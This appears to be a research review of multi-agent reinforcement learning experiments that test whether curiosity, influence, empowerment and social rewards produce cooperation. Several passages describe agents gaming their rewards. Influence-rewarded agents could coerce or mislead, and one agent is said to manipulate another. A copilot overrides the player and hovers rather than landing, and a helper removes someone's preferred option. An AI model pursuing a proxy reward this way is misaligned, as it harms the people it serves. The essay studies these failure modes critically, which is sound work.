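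Over five runs, agents with this reward showed no overall preference for each other. In a typical run of about 2,000 iterations, they strongly preferred each other around iteration 200, but this didn't last. Reward did build up faster while an agent was crossing its partner or its partner's shadow. But Fernando and colleagues point out that every predictor has limits, and an agent can find them without a partner. It can go back and forth over a motionless object until it finds a movement that its predictor gets wrong.

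This result counts against the idea that a curious AI would keep returning to people because they are the most interesting thing around. The other agent was the only thing in the simulated world that could respond, yet a fixed object still competed with it successfully. But the result comes from one curiosity formula and a very simple partner that could only slide along a circle. An agent rewarded for learning progress, or one with a more capable partner, might behave differently.

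### Rewards that need a partner

Fernando and colleagues then replaced curiosity with rewards for what they call being understood. The table compares the results.

| Reward | What earns it | Did the agents prefer each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Confident predictions that fail | No |
| Imitation | Copying the partner's pattern of crossings, or having one's own copied | Yes |
| Mutual influence | A growing statistical link between what an agent does and what its partner does, in both directions | Yes |
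| Mutual influence with delayed actions | The same, but each action takes effect two steps late | Yes |
| One-way influence | A growing link from the agent's own actions to its partner's | Yes |

The imitation reward compares the first five of an agent's last ten steps with the second five. An agent earns it by standing still while crossings begin and end around it, then moving to reproduce the pattern. It also earns the reward by moving to make a pattern, then standing still and sensing the same pattern repeated. The movement requirement prevents two agents from scoring perfectly by doing nothing, as they could if they were rewarded simply for behaving alike.

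The reward for mutual influence is looser. It measures how much information the crossings an agent feels while passive carry about the crossings it then makes, and the reverse. This information is calculated over the last 20 blocks of four steps, and the agent is rewarded for any increase over the value for the first 15 of those blocks. When actions are delayed, an agent can respond in time only by anticipating its partner. Agents trained this way moved around the circle together, occasionally stopping and catching up with each other.

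An agent can't earn any of these rewards from a motionless object, because nothing changes while the agent stands still beside it, and it can earn only a little from a shadow. The agents sought each other out because the designers had chosen rewards that depend on a responsive partner. These objectives are other-directed, although each agent calculates its reward from its own sensations and isn't told which crossings involve its partner.

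Meeting on a circle gives neither agent any benefit beyond the reward itself, so the researchers added a task in which one agent could benefit from the other. At the start of each episode, the first agent received a private signal that determined which half of the circle would earn it points. It gained 1 point for every step the second agent spent in that half and lost 1 point for every step the second agent spent in the other half. The second agent couldn't see the signal and earned no points wherever it went.

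The second agent didn't cooperate without the mutual-influence reward. With that reward, the first agent learned to steer the second into the correct half by interacting with it there, which gave the second agent reward of its own. The first agent found steering harder when Fernando and colleagues removed the reward for being influenced but kept the reward for influencing.

The second agent gave up nothing by going where its partner wanted, so the task doesn't show an agent making a sacrifice to help another. If one half of the circle had damaged the second agent without affecting its reward, the first agent could have led it there just as well. The paper describes the first agent as manipulating or guiding the second. The task also doesn't show anything about curiosity, since the comparison was between the mutual-influence reward and no intrinsic reward at all. The agents in each pair also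 learned habits suited to their particular partner, and Fernando and colleagues don't expect those habits to work with a stranger.

### Rallies and resets

In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained two curious agents to play Pong against each other. These agents look more cooperative, because their rallies kept getting longer. The researchers made both sides curious to find out whether their agents' success at other Atari games depended on opponents with fixed, programmed strategies.

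Their explanation of why curious agents stay alive in other games may also explain why these players kept the ball in play. Losing sends an agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so an agent rewarded for prediction error earns little there and avoids dying. In Pong, a missed ball leads to another familiar serve, while a long rally can produce new combinations of angles and positions. A miss by either player therefore reduces the reward for both.

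The players may have kept the rally going for its own sake, or only to avoid the familiar serve. A simple change to the game would distinguish the two explanations. If every missed ball brought up a new and complicated background, missing would earn more reward, and players that had seemed to cooperate should start missing on purpose. Players that valued the rally for its own sake would keep it going.

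### Robots that finish what someone started

Curiosity rewards an agent for being surprised. A group at Osaka University used the opposite drive, avoiding surprise, to make robots help people. Infants start handing people out-of-reach objects at around 14 months, without being asked or rewarded. *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior* (Baraglia, Nagai and Asada, 2014) proposed that they do it to get rid of a prediction error. An infant who sees someone reach for a clothespin expects that person to pick it up. If the person doesn't, the infant picks it up instead, and the prediction comes true.

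Baraglia (2016), in *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior*, describes a later version that works as follows.

1. The robot practises actions and counts which ones follow which. Suppose it has grasped a ball three times. Twice it then put the ball in an open box, and once it first had to open a closed one. After a grasp, it gives "put in the box" a probability of 2/3 and "open the box" a probability of 1/3.
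2. When it sees a person do something it has practised, it predicts the likeliest next action that is possible. If the person is holding a ball in front of a closed box, the robot can't predict that the ball will go in, so it predicts that the box will be opened.
3. It waits for as long as the person's current action usually takes. If the next action still hasn't happened, the prediction error starts to grow.
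4. When the error passes a threshold, the robot carries out the predicted action itself.

If P is the probability of the predicted action, T the usual duration and t the time that has passed, the error once t exceeds T is

error = P × (1 − e^−(t − T))

The threshold was 60% of P. If time is measured in seconds, the error reaches this threshold about 0.9 seconds after the person should have moved on. P appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the robot acts just as soon on a weak guess as on a strong one.

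Baraglia tested this on iCub, a humanoid robot, in ten trials with five people from the laboratory. When someone reached for a toy car from the side, the robot pushed the car for them in 80% of trials. When someone reached straight for a marker, the robot covered the marker every time. It began to act about five seconds after recognising the reach.

The simulated robots were much less helpful. In the 2014 version, the most experienced robot acted after 55% of the failed actions it saw but helped with only 19% of them. About two-thirds of its interventions were therefore no use, mostly because the action it predicted wasn't the one that would have helped. In the later simulation, for example, when a person reaches for a mug, the robot completes the action by grasping the mug and keeping it, which fulfils its prediction but leaves the person without the mug.

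Baraglia says that the robot does not intend to help, and that its help is a by-product of reducing error. *Predictive learning*, a review of the group's work, adds that the researchers designed all the robot's actions in advance. If the robot can only push toy cars and cover markers, it can't easily do much damage.

Nothing in the formula would stop a robot with a wider range of actions from finishing a harmful one. Suppose a robot has learned to close drawers, and sees someone start to close one and then stop because a child's fingers are in the way. When the drawer doesn't close as expected, the robot would close it. Nobody has tested this on these robots, but in a milder case from the iCub trials, one participant pulled back his hand and tried a different action, and the robot carried out the one he had abandoned.

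An agent rewarded for reducing prediction error would also do best with a partner who keeps still. Baraglia's robot can reduce the error only by finishing the predicted action. If it could also walk away, look elsewhere or hold the person's arms, any of these might reduce the error more than helping does. A curious agent may instead prefer a partner who keeps surprising it. Both rewards depend on how predictable the other person is, which has little to do with how well that person is doing.

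People may not enjoy this kind of help either. In a further study by Baraglia, 18 people worked on tasks with a robot. Performance was best when the robot helped whenever it could, but people preferred asking for help to having the robot step in when its prediction error was high.

### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Predicting another agent's behaviour doesn't require knowing what it needs. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave agents needs and tested whether seeing a partner's need was enough to make an agent meet it. Their agents aren't curious. Like an animal keeping its blood sugar steady, each has an internal energy level to regulate, and it earns reward by reducing its drive, which measures how far it is from a healthy state:

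r = β(drive before − drive after)

Here β only scales the reward. In the simplest experiment, one agent has food and its partner can't reach any. At each step, the first agent either eats or passes food to its partner. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step unless it gets food. The drive is 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so the reward for recovering is about 2.95 before scaling by β.

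Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food. One regulated only its own energy, and another could also see its partner's energy. A third couldn't see it, but half of its partner's drive counted as part of its own:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The fourth agent could see its partner's need and was coupled to it. Only the two coupled agents shared food reliably. An agent that could see its partner's need but wasn't coupled to it behaved much like one that couldn't see it.

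When an agent's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing food carries a 10% risk of losing 2.95, an average loss of about 0.3. An uncoupled agent gets nothing in return, while for a coupled agent, feeding its partner is worth about 1.5. By seeing its partner's energy, an agent learns only when passing would help, so the coupled agent that couldn't see it fed its partner too often, while the one that could waited until its partner was hungry.

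In a second experiment, the agent had to carry food along a five-cell corridor and work out its partner's energy from five numbers that stood in for something like a facial expression. It learned to read these expressions by matching its own expression to its own energy. Pairs survived for an average of 356 steps when the agent read its partner's expression but the reading didn't affect its drive, 2,147 when the reading fed into its drive, and 2,625 when the two were combined.

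An episode ended if either agent ran too low on energy. This rule didn't give a selfish agent a reason to keep its partner alive, though a rule like it could in other cases. Under this reward, an agent loses about as much when its energy drops as it gains when its energy recovers, so an agent that regulates only its own energy gains almost nothing by living longer.

The coupled agents came close to the top grade of prosocial behaviour. In a third simulated world, where both could move freely, one agent fetched food for another that was too weak to move, which enabled it to move again. The helper spent time and gave away food it could have eaten, even though its training rewarded it for maintaining its own energy. However, it gave up little, and the designers had also built the partner's energy into the reward. The agents that learned to read expressions also relied on those expressions being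 accurate. An agent that could change how its partner looked might have found it easier to make a starving partner look well fed than to feed it.

### Active inference in the prisoner's dilemma

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, combines prediction and preference in one objective. An agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which is low when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) had pairs of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each agent's preferences were the usual payoffs: 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating against a defector.

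In this model, minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising

average preference + H

where H is the agent's uncertainty about the outcome, measured with natural logarithms. At first each agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to do either. Cooperating has an average preference of 2 and defecting has 3, with the same uncertainty, so both defect. As they go on defecting, they learn that the result is always 2. An agent that counted only the payoffs would never stop, because even a tiny chance of getting 4 would make defecting look better than cooperating.

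The uncertainty term changes this because the agent hasn't tried cooperating, so that outcome is still uncertain, which adds about 0.69 to its value. By this formula, the agent tries cooperation once it thinks the chance of exploiting its opponent has fallen to about one in seven. The two agents then switch back and forth before settling on cooperation permanently. An interest in uncertain outcomes therefore helps these agents escape mutual defection, which is the best evidence in these experiments that something like curiosity can contribute to cooperation.

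But the agents cooperate partly because they are identical. They start with the same beliefs, learn at the same rate and make no random choices, so they always make the same move as each other. Each learns that cooperating brings a payoff of 3 and defecting a payoff of 2, and never experiences the higher payoff from defecting against a cooperator. When Demekas and colleagues switched off a trained agent's learning and matched it with a player that moved at random, it defected after every round in which the two had made different moves. If two agents learn at different rates, the faster one starts cooperating while the other is still defecting, and some pairs end up defecting permanently.

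Agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) estimate their partner's expected free energy and weigh it along with their own when choosing actions. As with Yoshida and Man's coupling, the designer decided in advance that the agents would take their partner into account.

### Curiosity bonuses for teams

Most research on curiosity in groups of agents aims to help a team find a good joint strategy faster, not to test whether curiosity leads to cooperation. Engineers add a bonus for exploring to a reward that the whole team shares, so the agents cooperate at least partly because doing so increases the shared reward.

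*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which eight agents start in two groups of four on opposite sides of a narrow corridor, and each group has to get through to the other side. The team reward depends on how far the agents are from their goals. If they all head straight for their goals, they collide and get stuck at the entrance, so at least one agent has to discover that moving aside helps.

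The usual method adds the two rewards:

total = team reward + β × exploration bonus

β is the weight of the bonus. In the corridor, β = 0.1 worked well, but 0.02 and 1 both did worse. Son and colleagues explain that an agent seeking novelty can confuse its teammates, which may then play safe, and the team's coordination collapses. Their method encourages exploration only as long as the team's performance doesn't fall.

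If anything, these results suggest that curiosity can conflict with teamwork, since the engineers had to limit curiosity to protect the team's performance.

### Dilemmas for curious agents

None of these experiments puts agents with only a curiosity reward into a social dilemma that is hard for them. Harvest and Cleanup, two standard test worlds that researchers have used to test rewards for influencing others, wouldn't do so either, because both dilemmas depend on agents wanting apples. In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some on the trees, and in Cleanup, they grow only if an agent goes off to clean a river. An agent rewarded only for curiosity has no use for apples, so it isn't resisting temptation when it leaves them on the tree.

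One way to make the test meaningful would be to reward each agent for the apples it picks itself and compare groups with and without an added curiosity reward.

A simulation could also make agents compete for knowledge. Suppose two curious agents share a machine. If both study it gently, each learns 3 bits. If one takes it apart, that agent learns 4 bits and the other learns nothing. If both start taking it apart, each learns 1 bit. An agent that counts only its own learning should take the machine apart whatever the other does, so its curiosity gives it the same reason to be selfish as wanting apples would.

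Language models would need separate tests. The agents in these simulations are small networks or hand-built models that were not trained on text, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a curiosity reward would change the way a chatbot treats people.

Belikov wrote in September 2026 that it was still an open question whether intrinsic rewards lead to communication and cooperation. Belikov proposed building a network of agents, each with its own intrinsic reward and no shared objective, to see whether any higher-level organisation develops.

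## Simulations in which another agent enters the reward

Fernando and colleagues' agents sought each other out only after their designers rewarded them for something that requires a partner. Most researchers who want trained agents to cooperate also make the reward depend on another agent, and do so from the start. The resulting behaviour depends on whether the reward measures how much one agent affects another, how much control the other agent has, or how well the other agent is doing.

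### Rewarding influence

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues gave agents extra reward for changing what other agents do. The program tests whether an action changed anything by comparing it with actions the agent didn't take.

1. It works out how likely the other agent is to make each possible move, given what the first agent just did.
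2. It substitutes actions the first agent could have taken instead, works out the other agent's probabilities after each one, and averages them. Each substitute counts in proportion to how likely the first agent was to choose it.
3. It measures how far the probabilities in step 1 are from the average in step 2.

If m stands for the other agent's possible moves, the influence in bits is

Σ p(m | action taken) log2[p(m | action taken) / p_average(m)]

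Suppose the first agent goes left or right equally often, and the second goes the same way 90% of the time. The second agent then goes left half the time overall, so each action earns 0.9 log2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log2(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which makes it a kind of effective empowerment over another agent's behaviour.

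Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, where an agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans the river, but an agent earns no points for cleaning and can't pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when agents leave more of them on the trees. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from the agent it hits.

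The table gives each group's total score at the end of training. The figures for inequity aversion, which penalises an agent when its score differs from the others', come from earlier work by Hughes and others.

| What the agents were rewarded for | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Apples and inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Apples and influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
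| Apples and influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Apples and influence, estimated with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Groups of agents given any version of the influence reward scored higher totals than groups rewarded only for apples, though no version was best in both games. The totals are a fair measure of cooperation here because a group can score well only if some agents clean or hold back from picking apples. But a Harvest group can also get a higher total when one agent never learns to pick apples, because the group then exploits the trees less, so Jaques and colleagues left out those runs.

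In one high-scoring Cleanup group, only one of the five agents earned the influence reward. It moved only to pursue apples, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. When it stood still, for example, an agent cleaning the river could tell that no apples had appeared yet. This information helped the others, and the influencer gave up little to provide it.

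In a smaller test that comes closer to rescue, one agent is shut in a box, and another can either open it or eat from an endless supply of apples outside. Agents rewarded only for eating apples never opened the box, while those also rewarded for influence opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. Opening the box briefly interrupts eating, but the rescuer's influence reward jumps as soon as the other agent can leave.

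All these agents also earned points for apples. The closest any came to acting on influence alone was in the message version of Cleanup, where the best setting trained messages only on influence but still trained movement on apples. The experiments therefore support the claim that an influence reward helps apple-seeking agents find ways to cooperate, but they are much weaker evidence of how agents rewarded only for influence would behave.

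### Influence by threat and deception

The influence formula has no term for whether the influenced agent benefits. Suppose an agent in Harvest guards a patch of apples with its beam, and others have learned to turn back 90% of the time when it faces them and to come forward 90% of the time when it looks away. If it faces them half the time, it keeps the apples and also earns 0.53 bits per action, the same as the agent that others willingly followed.

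Once the others treat its movements as a sign of apples, the agent could also mislead them by walking towards an empty patch to draw them away from a full one. The box test has a similar weakness, because a rescuer that could also shut the box might gain more influence by repeatedly trapping and releasing the other agent than by freeing it once.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions can be uncooperative, but argue that influence through messages has to be useful to the listener. A listener doesn't have to act on a message and is rewarded only for collecting apples, so it should learn to ignore messages that don't help it do so. In line with this, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and random starts. Some of that correlation may reflect runs in which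 everything went well.

The argument is good for agents that meet often and can check what they hear. It is weaker for a single meeting, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge, because a liar then has no future influence to lose. Even in repeated meetings, a speaker that is usually right can lie sometimes and keep its influence, since a listener would do worse by ignoring everything it said.

### Companions and adversaries

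An agent can also earn reward for how much control another agent has. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a companion for a video game that chooses whichever action is expected to lead to the highest value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

Transfer empowerment is the most information the companion's actions can carry to the player's later observations. It is high when the companion can affect what happens to the player.

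The game is a simple dungeon where characters take turns to move, shoot or wait, and enemies attack the nearest target. With any positive weight on the player's empowerment, the companion shot enemies that threatened the player, even if they posed no danger to the companion. With a weight of zero, it ignored the player, because its sensors didn't detect the player's death. The transfer term made it follow the player through a narrow corridor that an agent seeking only its own empowerment would have avoided.

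The companion would also die to save the player, because its reward gives more weight to the player's empowerment (0.5) than to its own (0.2). Suppose each character has 3 bits of empowerment while alive and none when dead, and transfer empowerment is zero once either has died. Saving the player is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and saving itself only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If those two weights were swapped, the companion would let the player die. Dying for the player is the top grade of prosocial behaviour, since the companion gives up its own empowerment, which is part of its objective. But the designers chose the weights by trial and error to put the player first.

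Under the basic formula, a companion that looked only two moves ahead didn't react to injuries that weren't about to be fatal, because characters in many games fight equally well until their health reaches zero. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made actions less reliable as health falls, so that an injury reduces empowerment at once.

The companion also sometimes fled from the player, because when it averaged over what the player might do next, it gave being shot by the player as much weight as anything else. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a rule, which they call trust, that leaves out actions by the player that would probably kill the companion. So an agent can treat someone as a threat if it predicts them badly, even when its reward depends heavily on how much control that person has. The evidence for all this comes from a handful of scenarios that the designers built to test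 particular duties. The designers describe what the companion did but give no success rates.

Two years later, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), turned the companion into an enemy. The new character still maximises its own empowerment, but it minimises the player's. This gives it a reason to corner or kill the player, just as maximising the player's empowerment gave the companion a reason to protect them.

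The transfer term stays positive for both the companion and the adversary, because each must be near the player, whether to help or to do damage. This shows the trouble with rewarding influence more directly, since both designs reward influence over the player and differ only in the sign on the player's own empowerment.

### A substitute for Asimov's laws

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes similar terms as a basis for safe robots. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them unless that would endanger a human, and protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Words such as "harm" and "obey" are hard to program, so Salge and Polani replace self-protection with the robot's own empowerment, and protection of the human with the human's empowerment. They replace obedience with transfer empowerment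 from the human to the robot, to keep the robot responsive to the human's actions.

The proposal is attractive because the robot doesn't need to understand language or custom, and because the same quantities apply to robots with very different bodies. Salge and Polani support it with small proof-of-principle scenarios.

However, the term matches obedience only loosely. If a person says "stop" and "go" equally often and the robot always does as told, 1 bit of information passes from the person's words to the robot's behaviour. The same is true if the robot always does the opposite. The term rewards the robot for responding reliably, so something else has to make it respond as the person wanted.

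Asimov's laws are also ranked, whereas a weighted sum lets a robot trade one goal against another. With the game companion's weights, and ignoring the transfer term, a robot would give up 1 bit of a person's empowerment for more than 2.5 bits of its own. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest avoiding such trades in games by choosing actions by the player's empowerment first and considering the other terms only afterwards. A robot that serves two people would still need a rule for combining their empowerment.

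### Keeping teammates responsive

Engineers can use a reward that does not distinguish between kinds of response if another reward supplies the goal. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) aims to fix a common fault in agents that learn together, in which each agent comes to expect particular behaviour from its partners and stops reacting to what they actually do. The paper adds an empowerment term to a reward that the whole team shares.

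For pairs, the added term was transfer empowerment from one agent's action to the other's next action. For larger groups, it was how much information the agents' combined actions can carry to the next state. This treats the group as a single agent instead of adding up its members' empowerment.

In one task, a speaker who can see obstacles has to guide a listener to one of six places using only five symbols. The listener arrived in 61% of episodes with transfer empowerment, compared with 41% for a standard method that trains the agents together. Transfer empowerment gave no gain in an easier version with three places and three symbols. Three agents that had to spread out over three landmarks succeeded in 96% of episodes with the group term and 81% without it, and the collision rate fell from 53% to 13%. Simulated cars with the group term collided less than half as often at junctions and gave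 way to each other.

These results are coordination, since the agents shared one reward for success and paid a penalty for crashing.

Agents with Jaques and colleagues' influence reward succeeded in only 62% of episodes of the landmark task, a lower rate than agents with no social term. Van der Heiden and colleagues point to the difference between actual influence, which that reward measures, and potential influence, which empowerment measures. An agent that always sends the same signal has no actual influence, however attentive its partner is. The influence reward therefore pushes an agent to keep varying its behaviour after it has found a good routine, whereas empowerment does not.

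### Widening another agent's choices

The companion needs a model of the game and of what the player can do in it. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could learn from watching another agent, called the leader. The helper gets no reward for the task and doesn't know the leader's goal. It is rewarded when the leader has more choice, on the theory that being able to reach more states helps with most goals. The idea draws on Turner and colleagues' theorems about keeping options open, which AI risk researchers usually treat as a warning.

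They estimate choice in three ways:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps.
- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the leader's state n steps from now, given how the leader usually behaves. It leaves out variety that comes from the helper's own movements, since the helper could otherwise earn reward by wandering about.
- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is the cheapest to compute.

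If a leader goes to four places equally often, its discrete choice is 4 and its entropic choice is 2 bits. If it goes to one of them 97% of the time and to each of the others 1%, its discrete choice is still 4 but its entropic choice is about 0.24 bits. In a world without random effects, entropic choice equals the leader's effective empowerment.

The first tests took place on a small grid. In one, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers stood on the switch when they looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. Otherwise, the leader never got the apple.

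In the other grid, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage and the leader could reach it alone. Helpers with a long horizon kept out of the way, but some with a short horizon blocked the entrance to the passage. They did this because the leader had fewer options inside the dead end than outside it, so its measured choice was lowest at the apple, where it wanted to go.

In a harder foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. The helper was rewarded only for how much immediate choice the leader had, not for apples, yet the leader collected about as many apples as it did with a helper that received the same apple reward as the leader. A helper that maximised the variety of states visited did far worse.

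In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for giving a leader more choice protected it by getting in the pursuers' way. The leader was caught less often than when helpers received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this is because the leader's reward arrives only when it is caught, while its choice changes at every step, which gives the helpers more to learn from. The result is evidence that choice is easier to learn from, not that a helper does better without knowing what someone wants. The pursuers also couldn't adapt, because their behaviour was fixed and they couldn't see the helpers.

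In both larger games, the program took the leader's immediate choice directly from the leader's network. With a person, the helpers would instead have to estimate it from observation.

Entropic and immediate choice have another weakness that these games didn't expose. The leader in the earlier example takes one exit 97% of the time because it is by far the best. If the helper blocks that exit and the leader then picks equally among the other three, its discrete choice falls from 4 to 3, but its entropic choice rises from 0.24 bits to 1.58. A helper rewarded for entropy would therefore gain by removing the option the leader cared about most. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that leaders with more immediate choice also earned more in foraging and tag, but the measure may track success less well for someone with a firm preference.

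The helpers in these games had no interests of their own to sacrifice. In foraging, a helper had no other use for the time it gave the leader. The study is strong evidence that a designer can specify useful help without specifying the goal, but it didn't test whether an agent would help at the expense of its own interests.

### What the designer puts in

Explicitly social rewards also count how well others are doing, usually measured in the same points the agent earns. For example, a penalty for earning more than others discourages an agent from eating apples while others clean. The objection to these rewards is that agents outside a simulation can't observe each other's rewards.

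*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) avoids this problem by having each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply that model to what it sees happen to others. An agent that has learned that walking through a door is worth 10 points assumes that walking through it is worth 10 points to everyone. The designers then decide how much that estimate should count.

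Their clearest test is Escape Room. In the version with five agents, three have to pull a lever at the same moment to open the door, and each loses 1 point by pulling. Any agent at the open door gains 10. Agents that count only their own points never learn to pull. Suppose two agents are already pulling and two are waiting at the door. If the fifth pulls too, it loses 1 point and the other four gain an average of 5 points each, so pulling increases its reward if that reward includes the others' average with a weight above 0.2. With such a term in their reward, agents reached the best possible group score of 17.

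The agents at the lever lose points that their training rewards, which meets the definition of help at a cost. But the same agents took the loss in every episode. The burden was also uneven in Cleanup when agents saw each other's true rewards and gained from each other's success. They collected 1,530 apples, the highest total, but the poorest agent got none and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents with inequity aversion and only estimates of each other's rewards collected about 12% fewer apples but split the apples and the cleaning almost evenly. Jaques and colleagues had found the same imbalance when they rewarded agents for everyone's apples. In Cleanup, every group that scored more than 20 points had at least one member with no positive score.

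Even a reward for fairness can lead to poor results. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents that could see the true rewards almost stopped picking apples or shot at each other, and finished with a total of −1,935. Shooting an agent fines it, so an agent that dislikes being behind can close the gap by shooting whoever is ahead.

Sometimes the designer comes close to naming the cooperative act. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, gave agents in Cleanup a motive to protect their reputation. If c is how much an agent has cleaned and c_avg is the group average, they add

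−α max(c_avg − c, 0) − β max(c − c_avg, 0)

with α around 2.7 and β around 0.18, so cleaning less than average costs about 15 times as much as cleaning more. Agents cleaned more when they could tell who had done what, and took turns at the river. So did 120 people who played the same game. That makes the model a plausible account of human behaviour, but the agents cleaned partly because their reward measured cleaning.

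The designs differ in how much they leave for the agents to work out.

| Added reward | What the designer supplied | Task reward as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | A reason to affect others, for good or ill | Yes, apples |
| Coupled empowerment | Whose control to raise or lower, and its weight | No |
| Another agent's choices | Whom to help | No |
| Estimated rewards of others | How much others' outcomes count | Yes, the agent's own points |
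| Reputation | Which act counts as contributing | Yes, apples |

The designers of these rewards gave the agents a reason to help but did not specify how. The companion worked out when to step in front of an enemy, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers worked out that they should stand on a switch.

The closest thing to a direct test of agents that seek only their own control is the companion that gave no weight to the player's empowerment. It did not protect the player from the enemy. The selfish agents in the other studies ignored the box and the lever because they were seeking points, so we can't infer from their behaviour what curious agents would have done.

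Concern for others could also arise without a designer writing it in. Hughes and colleagues describe work by Wang and others in which the motives of agents in Cleanup evolved. Altruistic motives didn't evolve when an agent's chance of passing on its motives depended only on its own score, but they could when the experimenters tied the success of group members together. Neither curiosity nor empowerment provides that condition.

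## Trials of assistants that widen a person's options

Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers assisted a program without knowing its goal. People are harder to help, because they make mistakes, change their minds and get annoyed. Researchers have tested assistants that aim to raise a person's empowerment in a video game and in a code editor. They have also run larger simulations in which software stands in for the person.

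### Clearing a path instead of guessing the destination

Most assistants infer a person's goal from their actions, then help them reach it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how this can go wrong with a robot that controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that they want B, so it opens only B. A robot that tried to raise the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave door A shut because the person can't fit through it, and door D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

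The choice of objective also affects what kind of help people get. If heavy boxes block a hallway, a robot could carry someone to the far end or move the boxes. Carrying the person requires knowing where they want to go and makes them a passenger, while moving the boxes lets them walk wherever they like.

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small grid where four heavy blocks hem in a simulated person. The person heads for a goal the assistant can't see, and the assistant can move the blocks. Each approach had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

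| How the assistant chooses | Person reached the goal | Average steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all the cells in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment instead avoided this problem, but it took nearly twice as many steps as one that guessed the goal correctly from a short list. An assistant with good reason to think it knows what someone wants should therefore act on that.

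### A copilot for a lunar lander

On the grid, Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. Counting end states doesn't work for a spacecraft because its position varies continuously, so almost every end state is different. For their trial with people, they instead simulated ten random sequences of thruster commands from the current state and used the variance of the final positions.

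Variance is a crude substitute for empowerment. If a craft is equally likely to end up at 0 or 10 metres, the variance is 25, but the pilot has at most 1 bit of control. If it is equally likely to end up at any of the 11 whole-metre positions from 0 to 10, the variance is only 10, but the pilot has up to 3.46 bits of control. Wind that scatters the craft would also raise the variance, although it reduces the pilot's control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute works only if noise is low and about the same everywhere.

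In the game, a player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot sees how the craft is moving and the player's last 20 commands, but not the flags. It can replace a command that it rates as much worse than its own best choice. Its reward is

r = game reward + c × variance

where the game reward includes points for landing at the right place. Du and colleagues compared a copilot with c = 0.001 to one with c = 0. Since both copilots earned reward for landing, the trial tested whether empowerment improves an assistant that already has a reason to help, not whether empowerment is enough by itself.

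Twenty people each played 25 practice games, then 50 with each of two copilots, without knowing how the copilots differed. The researchers balanced the order so that practice would not favor either copilot. People landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it.

Players also rated the copilots on a seven-point scale. The empowerment copilot scored higher than the other for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55) and for leaving players enough control (4.7 against 3.6). Of all the differences in ratings, only the first remained significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Players commented that the copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over the sideways thrusters. The trial is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that they felt more in control.

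The bonus helped only when its weight, c, was small. With a large c, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A craft that has landed can't go anywhere, so its variance is close to zero and it earns almost no bonus. Suppose a landing earns 100 points and the variance while hovering is 50 at each of 1,000 steps. Ignoring discounting, hovering for the whole game earns 50 points if c = 0.001, which is less than landing earns. If c = 0.01, it earns 500, and the copilot does best by never letting the player land.

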